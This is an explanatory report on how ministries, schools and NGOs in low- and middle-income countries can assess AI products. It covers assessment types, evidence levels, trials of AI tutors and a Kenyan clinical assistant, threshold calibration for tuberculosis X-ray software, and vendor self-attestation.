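# AI assurance for ministries, schools and NGOs in low- and middle-income countries

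## What AI assurance is, and why some buyers cannot produce it

AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy for a stated use and reporting the result to the people who must decide about it. The idea comes from accounting, where an outside accountant examines a company's figures so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them. Cybersecurity and quality management later adopted it. Specialists have developed AI assurance mostly in rich countries. Ministries, schools and NGOs in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, by the World Bank's income classes) now also buy AI products or accept them as gifts, but they often have nobody on staff who could test them.

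Three invented but ordinary buyers show the difficulty. A health ministry wants software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, for clinics that have an X-ray machine but no radiologist. A company has offered a district education office an AI tutor for its secondary pupils, free for the first year. A local NGO that works with displaced families has been offered a chatbot to answer the families' questions about identity papers, cash grants and clinics. Each buyer is a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI product to use. Each supplier, whether a company or a non-profit, is a vendor.

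### The parts of an assurance judgement

Assurance begins with a claim about a product in a stated use. "Our software detects tuberculosis" is too vague to check. A checkable claim specifies the patients, the clinics, the software's settings and its task, such as flagging adults who should go on to a laboratory test. The ministry then sets a criterion, such as the largest share of true cases it is willing to miss, and should do so before seeing any results. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, in this case most obviously the software's readings of X-rays from patients whose diagnosis a laboratory has confirmed. An assessor collects the evidence and compares it with the criterion. Someone then decides whether to buy the software, refuse it, buy it for some clinics only, or switch it off.

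These parts follow, with one change, the scheme in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) from CDEI, which was the UK government's advisory body on data and AI. *The roadmap* takes five elements from accounting: a relationship between three parties (the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it and the user of the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. The change is to end with the buyer's decision, because a ministry can receive a sound conclusion and still not know what to do with it. CDEI calls this the communication problem and distinguishes it from the information problem of finding out whether the system deserves trust. If either problem is unsolved, the ministry may trust software that misses sick people or reject software that would have found them.

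A single test is seldom enough for such a judgement. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that assurance should cover how people build and introduce a system as well as its results, and should continue throughout the system's life. They wrote interview questions for everyone from managers to affected people, a rubric of good practice and a template for the final report. They tried the package on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They call the results early evidence, which is fair because they tried it on only two tools. The package is designed for specialists in assurance, auditing or governance, so the education office would still have to find one.

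### Who assesses, and what they issue

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product, as when the tutor's vendor runs an accuracy test. The assessment is still first-party if the vendor hires a consultant it controls. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, and could be the education office, a central purchasing agency, or a consultant acting for either. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

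Writers on AI often use "second-party" differently from ISO/IEC. *Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses it for an assessor who has a contract with the company under examination, and keeps "third-party" for reviewers with no such contract. If the chatbot's vendor pays an independent laboratory for a test, ISO/IEC may well class the test as third-party, because its definition depends on control and user interest, not payment. Under the definition in *Going pro*, the same test is second-party. An NGO that reads "third-party tested" in a brochure should therefore ask who hired the tester. ISO/IEC's usage is still better for buyers, because it has a name for the checks they make themselves.

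Evaluation is the broadest term for what assessors do. It means measuring something about a system or its effects by a set procedure. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 policy brief by Dias from the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the example of a 2025 joint exercise by agencies from Singapore, Kenya, the UK and six other jurisdictions. The agencies tested for five kinds of harm in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that models' safeguards were weaker outside English.

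An audit compares a system, or the organisation behind it, with requirements set beforehand. BSI, the British standards body, sells such audits. Its auditors examine a client's algorithms, models and datasets and measure bias using methods from an international standard, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

Certification is a third party's statement that a product, an organisation or a person has met set requirements. A common reference point in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI risks. A certificate of this kind covers only the vendor's procedures, and a vendor with excellent procedures can still sell the education office a tutor that explains fractions badly in the local language. ISO/IEC also notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. Certifiers may themselves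 be accredited, which means that an authoritative body, usually a national one, has formally found them competent and impartial.

Regulation can make evaluation, audit or certification compulsory. The EU AI Act specifies what developers and deployers must check, how, and who is qualified to do it, depending on the system's risk. Dias reports that most developing countries have no AI law that requires assurance. One practitioner Dias interviewed said that the companies carrying out assurance in these countries are mainly those with clients abroad, and that they do it because of foreign rules such as the EU's. A vendor that sells only to the local education office does not have this reason to carry out assurance.

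### What the buyer cannot see

The tutor's vendor knows what data went into the product, where early trials went wrong and which complaints came in last term, while the education office has only a demonstration and a brochure. According to the UK government's list, an assessor may need to see the intended limits of the system's use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents on who governs it. Firms often do not share this information. Some want to protect commercial secrets, some fear exposing their systems to attack, and some never kept the records in a form they could share.

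Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* adds that, as a result, buyers have no reliable, independent basis for knowing whether a product will perform in their conditions, and vendors of good systems cannot credibly distinguish themselves from vendors of weak ones. Resaro sells AI testing and has an interest in this diagnosis, but the reasoning holds because the vendor of a poor AI tutor can make the same claims as the vendor of a good one.

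Often the vendor lacks the answers too. Many products are a layer of instructions, filters and screens on top of a general-purpose model that another company owns. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely deployed agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. School tutoring tools and aid chatbots differ from these agents, but a small vendor that builds on the same models is unlikely to get more information from the models' owners than the makers of the best-known agents do.

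The owners have not become more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their general-purpose models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall may be partly due to changes in the scoring, because the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. A score of 40 is still low. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models after release. The NGO's vendor may therefore be unable to find out how much text in the families' language the model was trained on.

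Good test results for the underlying model are not enough either. Dias argues that such tests miss faults introduced later by fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) or by the vendor's filters or standing instructions to the model. Many applications in developing countries are built on models from elsewhere, so someone has to test the finished product itself.

The people affected by an AI system's errors have the least information about it. A patient whose tuberculosis the software misses did not choose the software and may never learn that it read the X-ray. CDEI's table of assurance roles gives developers, executives and frontline users a part in demonstrating that a system is trustworthy. For affected individuals the entry is "N/A", and they appear only as people who need to understand enough to exercise their rights. Under the stricter standard in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening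 the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, well-founded trust must extend beyond buyers and deployers to governments and affected communities, and information about assurance must reach them too. This standard matters more for aid and public services than for consumer products, because a family that depends on an NGO for its cash grant usually cannot go elsewhere as a dissatisfied customer can.

### Why the buyer cannot simply run the tests

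A buyer who cannot see inside a product can still test it from outside, given people, money and time. Dias's brief is mainly about why these are scarce in developing countries. It draws on desk research, consultations with a Partnership on AI working group, and interviews with 20 assurance practitioners working in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, including people from civil society, assurance firms and universities. These sources are good evidence of the obstacles practitioners face but weak evidence of how common each one is, and the brief does not measure how many ministries or schools have tried to test a product and failed.

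Skills may be the hardest thing to buy. Technical tests require machine learning, coding and statistics. Judging effects on people requires social science, often law, and always knowledge of the field, which the ministry would get from tuberculosis clinicians and the education office from teachers. Dias reports that training is often too expensive, that courses are few and that skilled people emigrate for better pay. One interviewee added that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and funds to take on AI. Wealthy countries can lack these skills too. The UK counted more than 524 companies in its AI assurance market, but its government reported in September 2025 that they had trouble finding people with the full range of skills, and that no existing certificate of competence came from a nationally accredited organisation.

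Public funding is also limited. Dias puts initial allocations for AI trust and safety at roughly US$2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $82 million for the AI safety institute in the United States, $65 million in the UK, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. The two sets of figures may not count the same things, so the comparison is rough. Larger budgets of this kind would still do little for the education office. The UK government says its institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, which do not include whether an AI tutor teaches well.

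Small buyers can easily overestimate how much a lack of computing power limits them. Many of the practitioners told Dias that its scarcity was a major problem. According to the brief, 75 per cent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, are in the United States, and renting them from Google costs between about 500 and 64,000 dollars a month. As an example of what a large test costs, Dias cites HELM, a Stanford benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), which took 38,001 dollars in access fees for commercial models and an estimated 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. But that example, from 2022, covers 30 models in 42 scenarios, with more than 17 million queries. The NGO has one chatbot to test, and it could learn a good deal from a few hundred well-chosen questions, at a trivial computing cost. Its main expense would be paying people to write the questions and judge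 the answers.

Having many languages to cover multiplies that labour. Africa has an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 languages, and India has more than 120. Translation is only part of the work, as one of Dias's cases shows. A widely used English test of social bias in language models has no category for caste. To make an Indian version, researchers had to do several things before they could run the first experiment. They went through the question templates by hand, employed annotators to judge whether each was relevant, translated them into seven languages by machine, had human translators check the results, and devised new metrics. Participants in the 2025 joint exercise also concluded that automated translation of datasets was insufficient.

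Cost or law can prevent access. Fees for testing closed models through their owners' interfaces can reach thousands of dollars, and data-protection rules may prevent testing even when the money is available. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to combine federated learning, in which the data stay on local devices, with blockchain cryptography to assess AI safety within national and regional law. Dias thinks simple anonymisation could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the cost. The health ministry could face a similar problem if it wanted to send patients' X-rays to a laboratory abroad.

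Buyers need enough expertise to understand an assurance report, even when a competent tester provides it for free. On a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Vukosi Marivate, a researcher on African-language technology, argued that people must be able to understand an assurance framework locally, and that policymakers need the capacity to monitor the systems it covers, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026).

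### Four routes, and what to ask of each

Since many organisations lack the means to design assurance of their own, Kim and colleagues want trained outsiders to do it by a common method. A buyer in an LMIC has four main ways to lean on someone else's work:

- **Vendor self-attestation:** the vendor states that its product meets stated requirements, and the buyer relies on the statement.
- **Shared testing bodies:** one organisation tests products on behalf of many deployers, as researchers have done with software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis.
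- **Regional standards:** neighbouring countries agree on common requirements and may go on to accept one another's assessments.
- **Donor-funded audits:** the funder of a programme pays an outsider to examine the product or the organisation that deploys it.

The first question to ask about an assessment is who is paying for it, because the payer usually chooses what the assessor examines. CDEI warned that companies can commission assurance only on the points that help their reputation. Donors also have interests, especially if they have already announced the programme.

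Whether anyone can catch a mistake depends on who sees the evidence. A one-line verdict may be enough for the NGO if it has good reason to trust the assessor. Otherwise, the NGO or someone acting for it needs to see what the assessor tested, on whom, and which cases went wrong.

Whether a test result applies in a particular place depends on the patients, pupils, languages and equipment there. It also depends on what the test measured, because accuracy on stored X-rays does not show that a tool improves care in a clinic.

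The last question is what happens after an update. The vendor can change the product, and the owner of the underlying model can change the model, without the buyer noticing. An education office that approves its tutor in January may have a different one under the same name by June. ISO/IEC uses the word "surveillance" for repeating an assessment so that a statement of conformity stays valid. But clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service, according to Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*.

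## What evidence a buyer needs, and when a result from elsewhere carries over

To show that the education office's AI tutor works, a vendor might cite a high score on a mathematics benchmark, a large number of regular users, a survey in which pupils say they feel confident, or a rise in exam marks. These support different claims, and a product can do well on one and badly on another. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sorts such evidence into four levels: how well the system performs, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they know or do, and whether it improves the programme's intended outcome, such as learning, health or income.

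The Center for Global Development, which researches development policy, convened 30 experts to agree on the playbook because engineers and economists were using the word "evaluation" for different things. The playbook's main readers are people who build products, but buyers can use it as a list of what to ask a vendor for. According to the Center's *The London Convening*, the experts thought a minimum standard for each level could help governments say what they expect when they procure AI products.

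### Four levels of evidence

FarmerChat is a useful case because its maker, Digital Green, has published something about each level. The AI service answers smallholder farmers' questions about planting, pests, fertiliser and livestock by voice, text or image, and reaches about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. The figures here come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which a fellow at the Center wrote with Digital Green's chief executive, so they are partly the vendor's account of its own product.

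To test system performance, a team decides which qualities an answer must have, collects typical questions with expert-approved answers (a golden dataset) and scores the system against them. It also tries hostile and unusual questions (red-teaming). On one benchmark of crop advice, Digital Green raised FarmerChat's average recall, the share of correct responses that the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 by training it further. The model may still be missing nearly half of what it should find. Progress also differed by crop, so a ministry whose farmers depend on a crop with weaker results would learn little from the average. A team can use this kind of test to rule out a product, but not to show that farmers will use the app.

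Use is the easiest thing to measure, because the product can record it automatically. When Digital Green removed a long registration form, 21 per cent more people completed sign-up. Queries rose by 31 per cent in a partnership where a phone company waived data charges. Both figures help explain what had kept farmers away, but neither shows that the advice was good, since a farmer may ask a second question because the first answer was useless. Farmers who looked at FarmerChat's visual stories had longer sessions, which Digital Green accepts could mean confusion as well as interest.

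Evidence about change in users comes from surveys, interviews and observed behaviour. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten FarmerChat users said they had taken practical action on their farms because of its advice. Acting on advice is a step closer to a better harvest than sending a query. But the farmers reported it themselves, and the figure includes any who acted on bad advice. A survey of users also leaves out people who don't use the service. Women make up only 35 per cent of FarmerChat's users, and in interviews Digital Green traced women's caution to low trust in a male-dominated sector.

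To measure a product's effect on outcomes, evaluators need to know what would have happened without it. They usually find out through a randomised controlled trial, in which they give the product to randomly chosen people, classrooms or clinics and compare them with the rest. Digital Green is running such trials of FarmerChat with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux, but has no results yet. FarmerChat has handled 16 million interactions, and an agriculture ministry considering it today would have fair evidence that farmers use it and say they act on it, but no evidence on whether it raises their harvests or incomes.

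No single measure of performance, use or user behaviour reliably predicts long-term outcomes, according to the playbook, so it suggests combining several into an index that stands in for the outcome. Such an index could help a vendor decide whether to pay for a trial, but it is much weaker evidence for a ministry that wants to put a product in every clinic.

### What the 2026 tutor trials found

The most encouraging trial for the education office took place in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks pupils questions instead of giving them solutions. For eight weeks it took up about half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher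 introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards.

Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of pupils' queries aimed at building skills also rose, from 68 per cent in the first week to 90 per cent in the last. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan beforehand and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the mathematics tests. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record such plans, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and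 1,423 in the balanced panel, which normally means those with results from both the start and the end.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied a different AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. In grades that the researchers chose at random, pupils spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software. The programme raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research.

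Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo may be one reason. The message logs show that almost every pupil (96 per cent) tried it at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which the pupil made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A vendor could truthfully report that 96 per cent of pupils had used the tutor, but that figure alone would mislead an education office about how much they used it.

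Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a higher figure from the same trial. *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* emphasizes 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate is legitimate, and the other figures are lower partly because they include pupils who had already left the remedial sessions. But a buyer has to know whether a figure describes the effect of offering a product or of using it, because a school district pays to offer it.

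*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a negative result from the University of Maryland. The trial randomised 30 instructors with 2,379 students and gave one group's courses a study assistant that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could draw on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the statistical support was weaker. Recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower in the same-course comparison.

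These effects are very large for a tool that so few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of those with access ever did. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations had come through those users, they would have lost about 2.5 on average, which isn't believable. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and better evidence that most students will ignore a chatbot, even one on the course's own website, if the course doesn't require them to use it. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares the trial with another study that shared a researcher, in which a little AI-powered mathematics practice seemed to help struggling middle-school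 pupils.

Measures of use can also miss a benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a trial with 7,200 students, instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Learning improved, although course activity records and course evaluations showed no change. Schools worry more about the opposite case, in which students do better in practice but learn less. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems and then did worse in exams without it. An evaluator who looked only at the practice problems would have missed this harm. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided it.

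### A clinical assistant in Kenya

The best evidence on AI clinical assistants in an LMIC comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and are not physicians, see most patients. Penda added a language model to its electronic records to comment on the officers' notes and suggest diagnoses, tests and treatment.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits found that officers with the assistant wrote better notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose better treatment plans. Their patients did not clearly do better. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2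 per cent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate leaned towards a benefit, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

One weak point was that clinicians often did not fully follow the assistant's advice. The expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated about 92 per cent of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 of these cases. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions to follow or not follow the advice clinically unjustified. Nearly all patients in the trial also recovered, and better notes may do little for patients who would have recovered anyway.

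*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier safety review of the same clinics, shows why a ministry needs more than one good score for system performance. Physicians read 1,469 records from 2024. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99 per cent of them, which alone would make the product look nearly perfect, but in 7.8 per cent it contained a recommendation that could have caused harm. Clinicians included 67 of those 115 recommendations, fully or in part, in their final notes. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

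### Why a result may not carry over

None of these trials took place where the next buyer works. Their results may not carry over if there is a change in the people, the language, the equipment and working routine, or the product. Each change has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one applies.

An average effect can hide differences between people. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more, with each additional standard deviation at the start adding 0.195 to the effect. If that relation is a straight line, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. An education office that wants the tutor for pupils who have fallen behind should expect an effect closer to 0.06 than to the average. Results for medical tools can also depend on the patients and where they live. The Kenyan assistant flagged a blood-oxygen reading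 of 95 per cent as abnormal, but the reviewers did not regard that reading as a warning sign in Nairobi, which lies about 1,800 metres above sea level.

Language affects both quality and safety. The joint exercise of 2025 found weaker safeguards outside English, so a vendor's English safety score gives the NGO little reason to trust its chatbot with families who write in another language. Translating a test is not enough either. When researchers adapted a bias test for India, they had to deal with a missing category for caste. For a bias score to mean much, the NGO would first have to find out which groups in its area face prejudice and how people express it.

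Models can misinterpret local usage even in English. In the Kenyan safety review, the assistant expanded "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A test written in textbook English would not have caught this error. Whether a tool uses speech or writing also matters. Sierra Leonean teachers reported gaps in both reading and digital skills among their pupils, and a tutor that works through written messages gives the least help to pupils who read poorly.

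Equipment and routine can matter as much as the model. The Sierra Leonean classrooms had one device for every two pupils, teachers with a day's training and fixed lesson times, and Google and Fab AI regard the teachers' work as no less essential than Gemini. They also note that voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5 per cent. An education office that only handed out logins would be buying a different intervention from the one used in Sierra Leone. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) describes an experiment in 83 residential government schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. All the schools had Khan Academy, and the experiment tested whether a stronger structure for using it would raise use and learning. The paper reports very large learning gains. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut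 and colleagues, 2026), which covers an experiment on AI help within mathematics practice, similarly concludes that the tutor's value depends on a structure that makes pupils work on their mistakes.

A version change is the hardest of the four for a buyer to notice. In 2024 the Kenyan assistant gave recommendations only when a clinician pressed a button, but the version in the 2025 trial produced them automatically while the clinician wrote notes. The 7.8 per cent rate of harmful advice was measured on the earlier version, so it doesn't show whether the later one does better or worse. In Sierra Leone the model changed during the trial, with pupils using Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three.

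The playbook tells evaluators to test one frozen version, or a small number of them. Google let the update through because schools would also receive it in ordinary use. Testing a frozen version gives a clear result, but that version may be gone by the time the ministry signs a contract. If the product changes during the test, the result doesn't describe any single version. Some updates change very little, but a buyer can learn this only by measuring again. For example, after Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default on the exercise page in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

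### Setting the threshold on an X-ray reader

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is the most precise example of how a result that is sound in one place can be wrong in another. The software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. The health programme chooses a threshold and sends everyone above it for a laboratory test. Lowering the threshold finds more people with tuberculosis but also sends more people without it for testing. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

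The World Health Organization advises programmes to calibrate the software's threshold for each setting and population. Its reviewers had found that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even with the same software at the same threshold. A comparison of 12 such products on the same test can help the health ministry choose one, but not decide where to set the threshold.

Even if accuracy did not vary, the software's usefulness would depend on how common the disease is. Suppose the ministry screens 9,000 people with software that has 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity. If 2 per cent (180 people) have tuberculosis, the software flags 162 of them. It also flags 30 per cent of the 8,820 people without the disease, which adds 2,646. The table compares this with a district where only 0.5 per cent have tuberculosis.

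| | 2% have tuberculosis | 0.5% have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 180 | 45 |
| Flagged, with tuberculosis | 162 | about 40 |
| Flagged, without tuberculosis | 2,646 | about 2,687 |
| Total sent for a laboratory test | 2,808 | about 2,727 |
| Share of those tested who have tuberculosis | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Laboratory tests for each case found | 17 | 67 |

The laboratory does almost the same amount of work in both districts but finds a quarter as many cases in the second, even though the vendor's accuracy figures would be correct in both. The gap between real programmes can be wider. A screening project in Manila found tuberculosis in 4.3 per cent of the people it screened, while one in Uganda found it in about 0.7 per cent.

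The Manila project shows how a programme can set a threshold without a full research study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the research centre Epicentre did this with the software CAD4TB in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of the city. Before the software arrived, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people, or 35 per cent, for a laboratory test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and found that a threshold of about 27 would refer the same share. They started at 25 to miss fewer people.

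Laboratory capacity then limited referrals to about 30 a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, which is again about 35 per cent. At a threshold of 25 the software referred 37.5 per cent, so after two weeks the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, the team found that a threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 cases on record. The extra tests had therefore found one case for about every 57 done, and the team raised the threshold to 32.

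The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60, which would have saved the programme 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 25.9 per cent. Those 88 cases took about 18 tests each to find, far fewer than were needed to find each of the seven cases that the team decided it could miss. People who scored below the threshold had a laboratory test only if they had symptoms, so the team could not count all the missed cases. Matching the radiologists' referral rate also reproduces their workload but does not show whether the software picks out the right people.

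In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) report screening 52,835 people in Uganda with another product, qXR. For most of the study, they sought a laboratory test for anyone who scored at least 0.1, well below the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5. At 0.5, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 79.1 per cent and a specificity of 94.8 per cent. At 0.1, sensitivity rose to 89.9 per cent and specificity fell to 83.6 per cent. The sensitivity estimates depend heavily on how common tuberculosis was among untested people with scores below 0.1. The study assumed that one in 1,000 people with scores that low had the disease. If the true figure was three in 1,000, estimated sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold drops to 65.6 per cent.

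The Ugandan team also asked whether men and women, and older and younger people, should have different thresholds. Separate thresholds could help because tuberculosis was about four times as common among the men, and older people more often had abnormal X-rays without having the disease. A man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had the same 2 per cent chance of a positive laboratory test as a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89. But at equal specificity, separate thresholds raised sensitivity only from 75.0 to 76.9 per cent. A ministry with little analytical capacity would do better to get one threshold right before it tries separate ones for four groups.

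Calibration can also go out of date when the software is updated. Before the Manila team began, experts told it that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. A programme that installed the new version but kept its old threshold could miss people with tuberculosis, and staff would see nothing wrong on screen.

### What a buyer can borrow and what it must check at home

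Demands for local evidence can do harm. If every ministry had to run its own outcome trial before buying, most would buy nothing, and people whose illness an X-ray reader could have detected would go undiagnosed. Few buyers could run such a trial anyway. The Kenyan study had nearly 10,000 patients and still could not establish whether the assistant had a modest benefit. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that the study's researchers credit to Sam Waton and Jishnu Das. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues), the forerunner of the playbook, advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for impact trials too early.

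The objection holds against running outcome trials in every country. It is much weaker against local checks in general, because the evidence that carries over least well is mostly the cheapest to collect. Setting Manila's first threshold took 641 stored X-rays and a ranked list of scores. WHO's research programme on tropical diseases publishes a more rigorous toolkit, but it calls for a full research study that some programmes cannot carry out, so Carnimeo and colleagues developed their shortcut. An NGO can likewise build a golden dataset in the families' own language, with the playbook's minimum of 30 to 50 items, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a trial.

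An outcome trial from elsewhere is useful evidence when the local programme shares the features that seem to have produced the result. For the Sierra Leonean tutor, these are timetabled lessons, teachers who prepare them, enough devices and pupils who can read the messages. The education office can check each of these without a statistician. If it can't provide them, the Tennessee result is probably a better guide to the results to expect, although the pupils there live in a much richer country.

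Evidence of harm carries over to dissimilar settings more readily than evidence of benefit. If the assistant misread clinicians' abbreviations in Nairobi, a ministry elsewhere has good reason to test whether it can read the ones its own clinicians use, even if its clinics differ from Penda's in other ways. A reassuring safety result is weaker evidence elsewhere, because the new setting may have abbreviations, drugs and diseases that the reviewers never saw.

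A buyer needs some evidence from its own setting, because no outside trial, however good, can supply it. This includes how common the disease is among the people the ministry will screen, how many tests its laboratory can handle, whether the chatbot interprets families' messages correctly, and whether clinicians and pupils use the product as its makers intended.

A larger local study makes sense when a purchase would be expensive or hard to reverse and no comparable trial exists. A buyer can often build one into the roll-out by starting with some randomly chosen schools or clinics and comparing them with those still waiting. Abrol and colleagues report that the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, an AI platform that gives pupils feedback on their essays, alongside a randomised evaluation. Pupils who used it wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests, and the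 state then extended it to all its schools. Letrus now operates in six more Brazilian states, which could start from that result and focus on finding out whether their teachers would use it.

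## Vendor self-attestation

Vendor self-attestation costs the buyer the least of the four routes, and a buyer who does nothing else relies on it by default. The education office takes this route if it goes only by the tutor's brochure. How far the office should trust the vendor's claims depends mainly on whether anyone could find out they were false and what the vendor would then lose.

### Forms of declaration

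Manufacturers of ordinary goods have long issued supplier's declarations of conformity, which are signed statements that a product such as a radio meets a named standard. In 2019, researchers at IBM proposed a similar document for AI services, called a factsheet. A model card is a developer's short account of what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards, or a whole product, and can run to more than a hundred pages. Developers usually write both kinds of card for a general audience, so the cards are unlikely to mention the families an NGO serves or the language those families speak.

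In a procurement fact sheet, the vendor answers the buyer's questions. The *FactSheet for AI Systems* was written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, mainly American state and local governments. Vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about each function of the system, its default settings, its training data and its performance. The coalition keeps completed sheets in a public registry. Other buyers write their own questionnaires. Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, officials ask vendors about bias testing, security and training data during procurement, and use the answers when setting contract requirements.

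A vendor may also show a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. An outside certifier issues it, so it isn't self-attestation, but a buyer can easily mistake it for proof that the product works. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certifier checks that the vendor does these things but doesn't test how well its products perform, such as how many tuberculosis cases its X-ray software misses. The certificate may also cover only part of the vendor's business, so the buyer should read its statement of scope.

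*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that American agencies use ISO certificates and SOC II reports, which cover security controls, as a rough guide to a vendor's basic practices. No comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour, bias or fit with a particular setting. The security certificates are still useful as a sign that someone at the company keeps records and is accountable for faults.

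### The argument for trusting declarations

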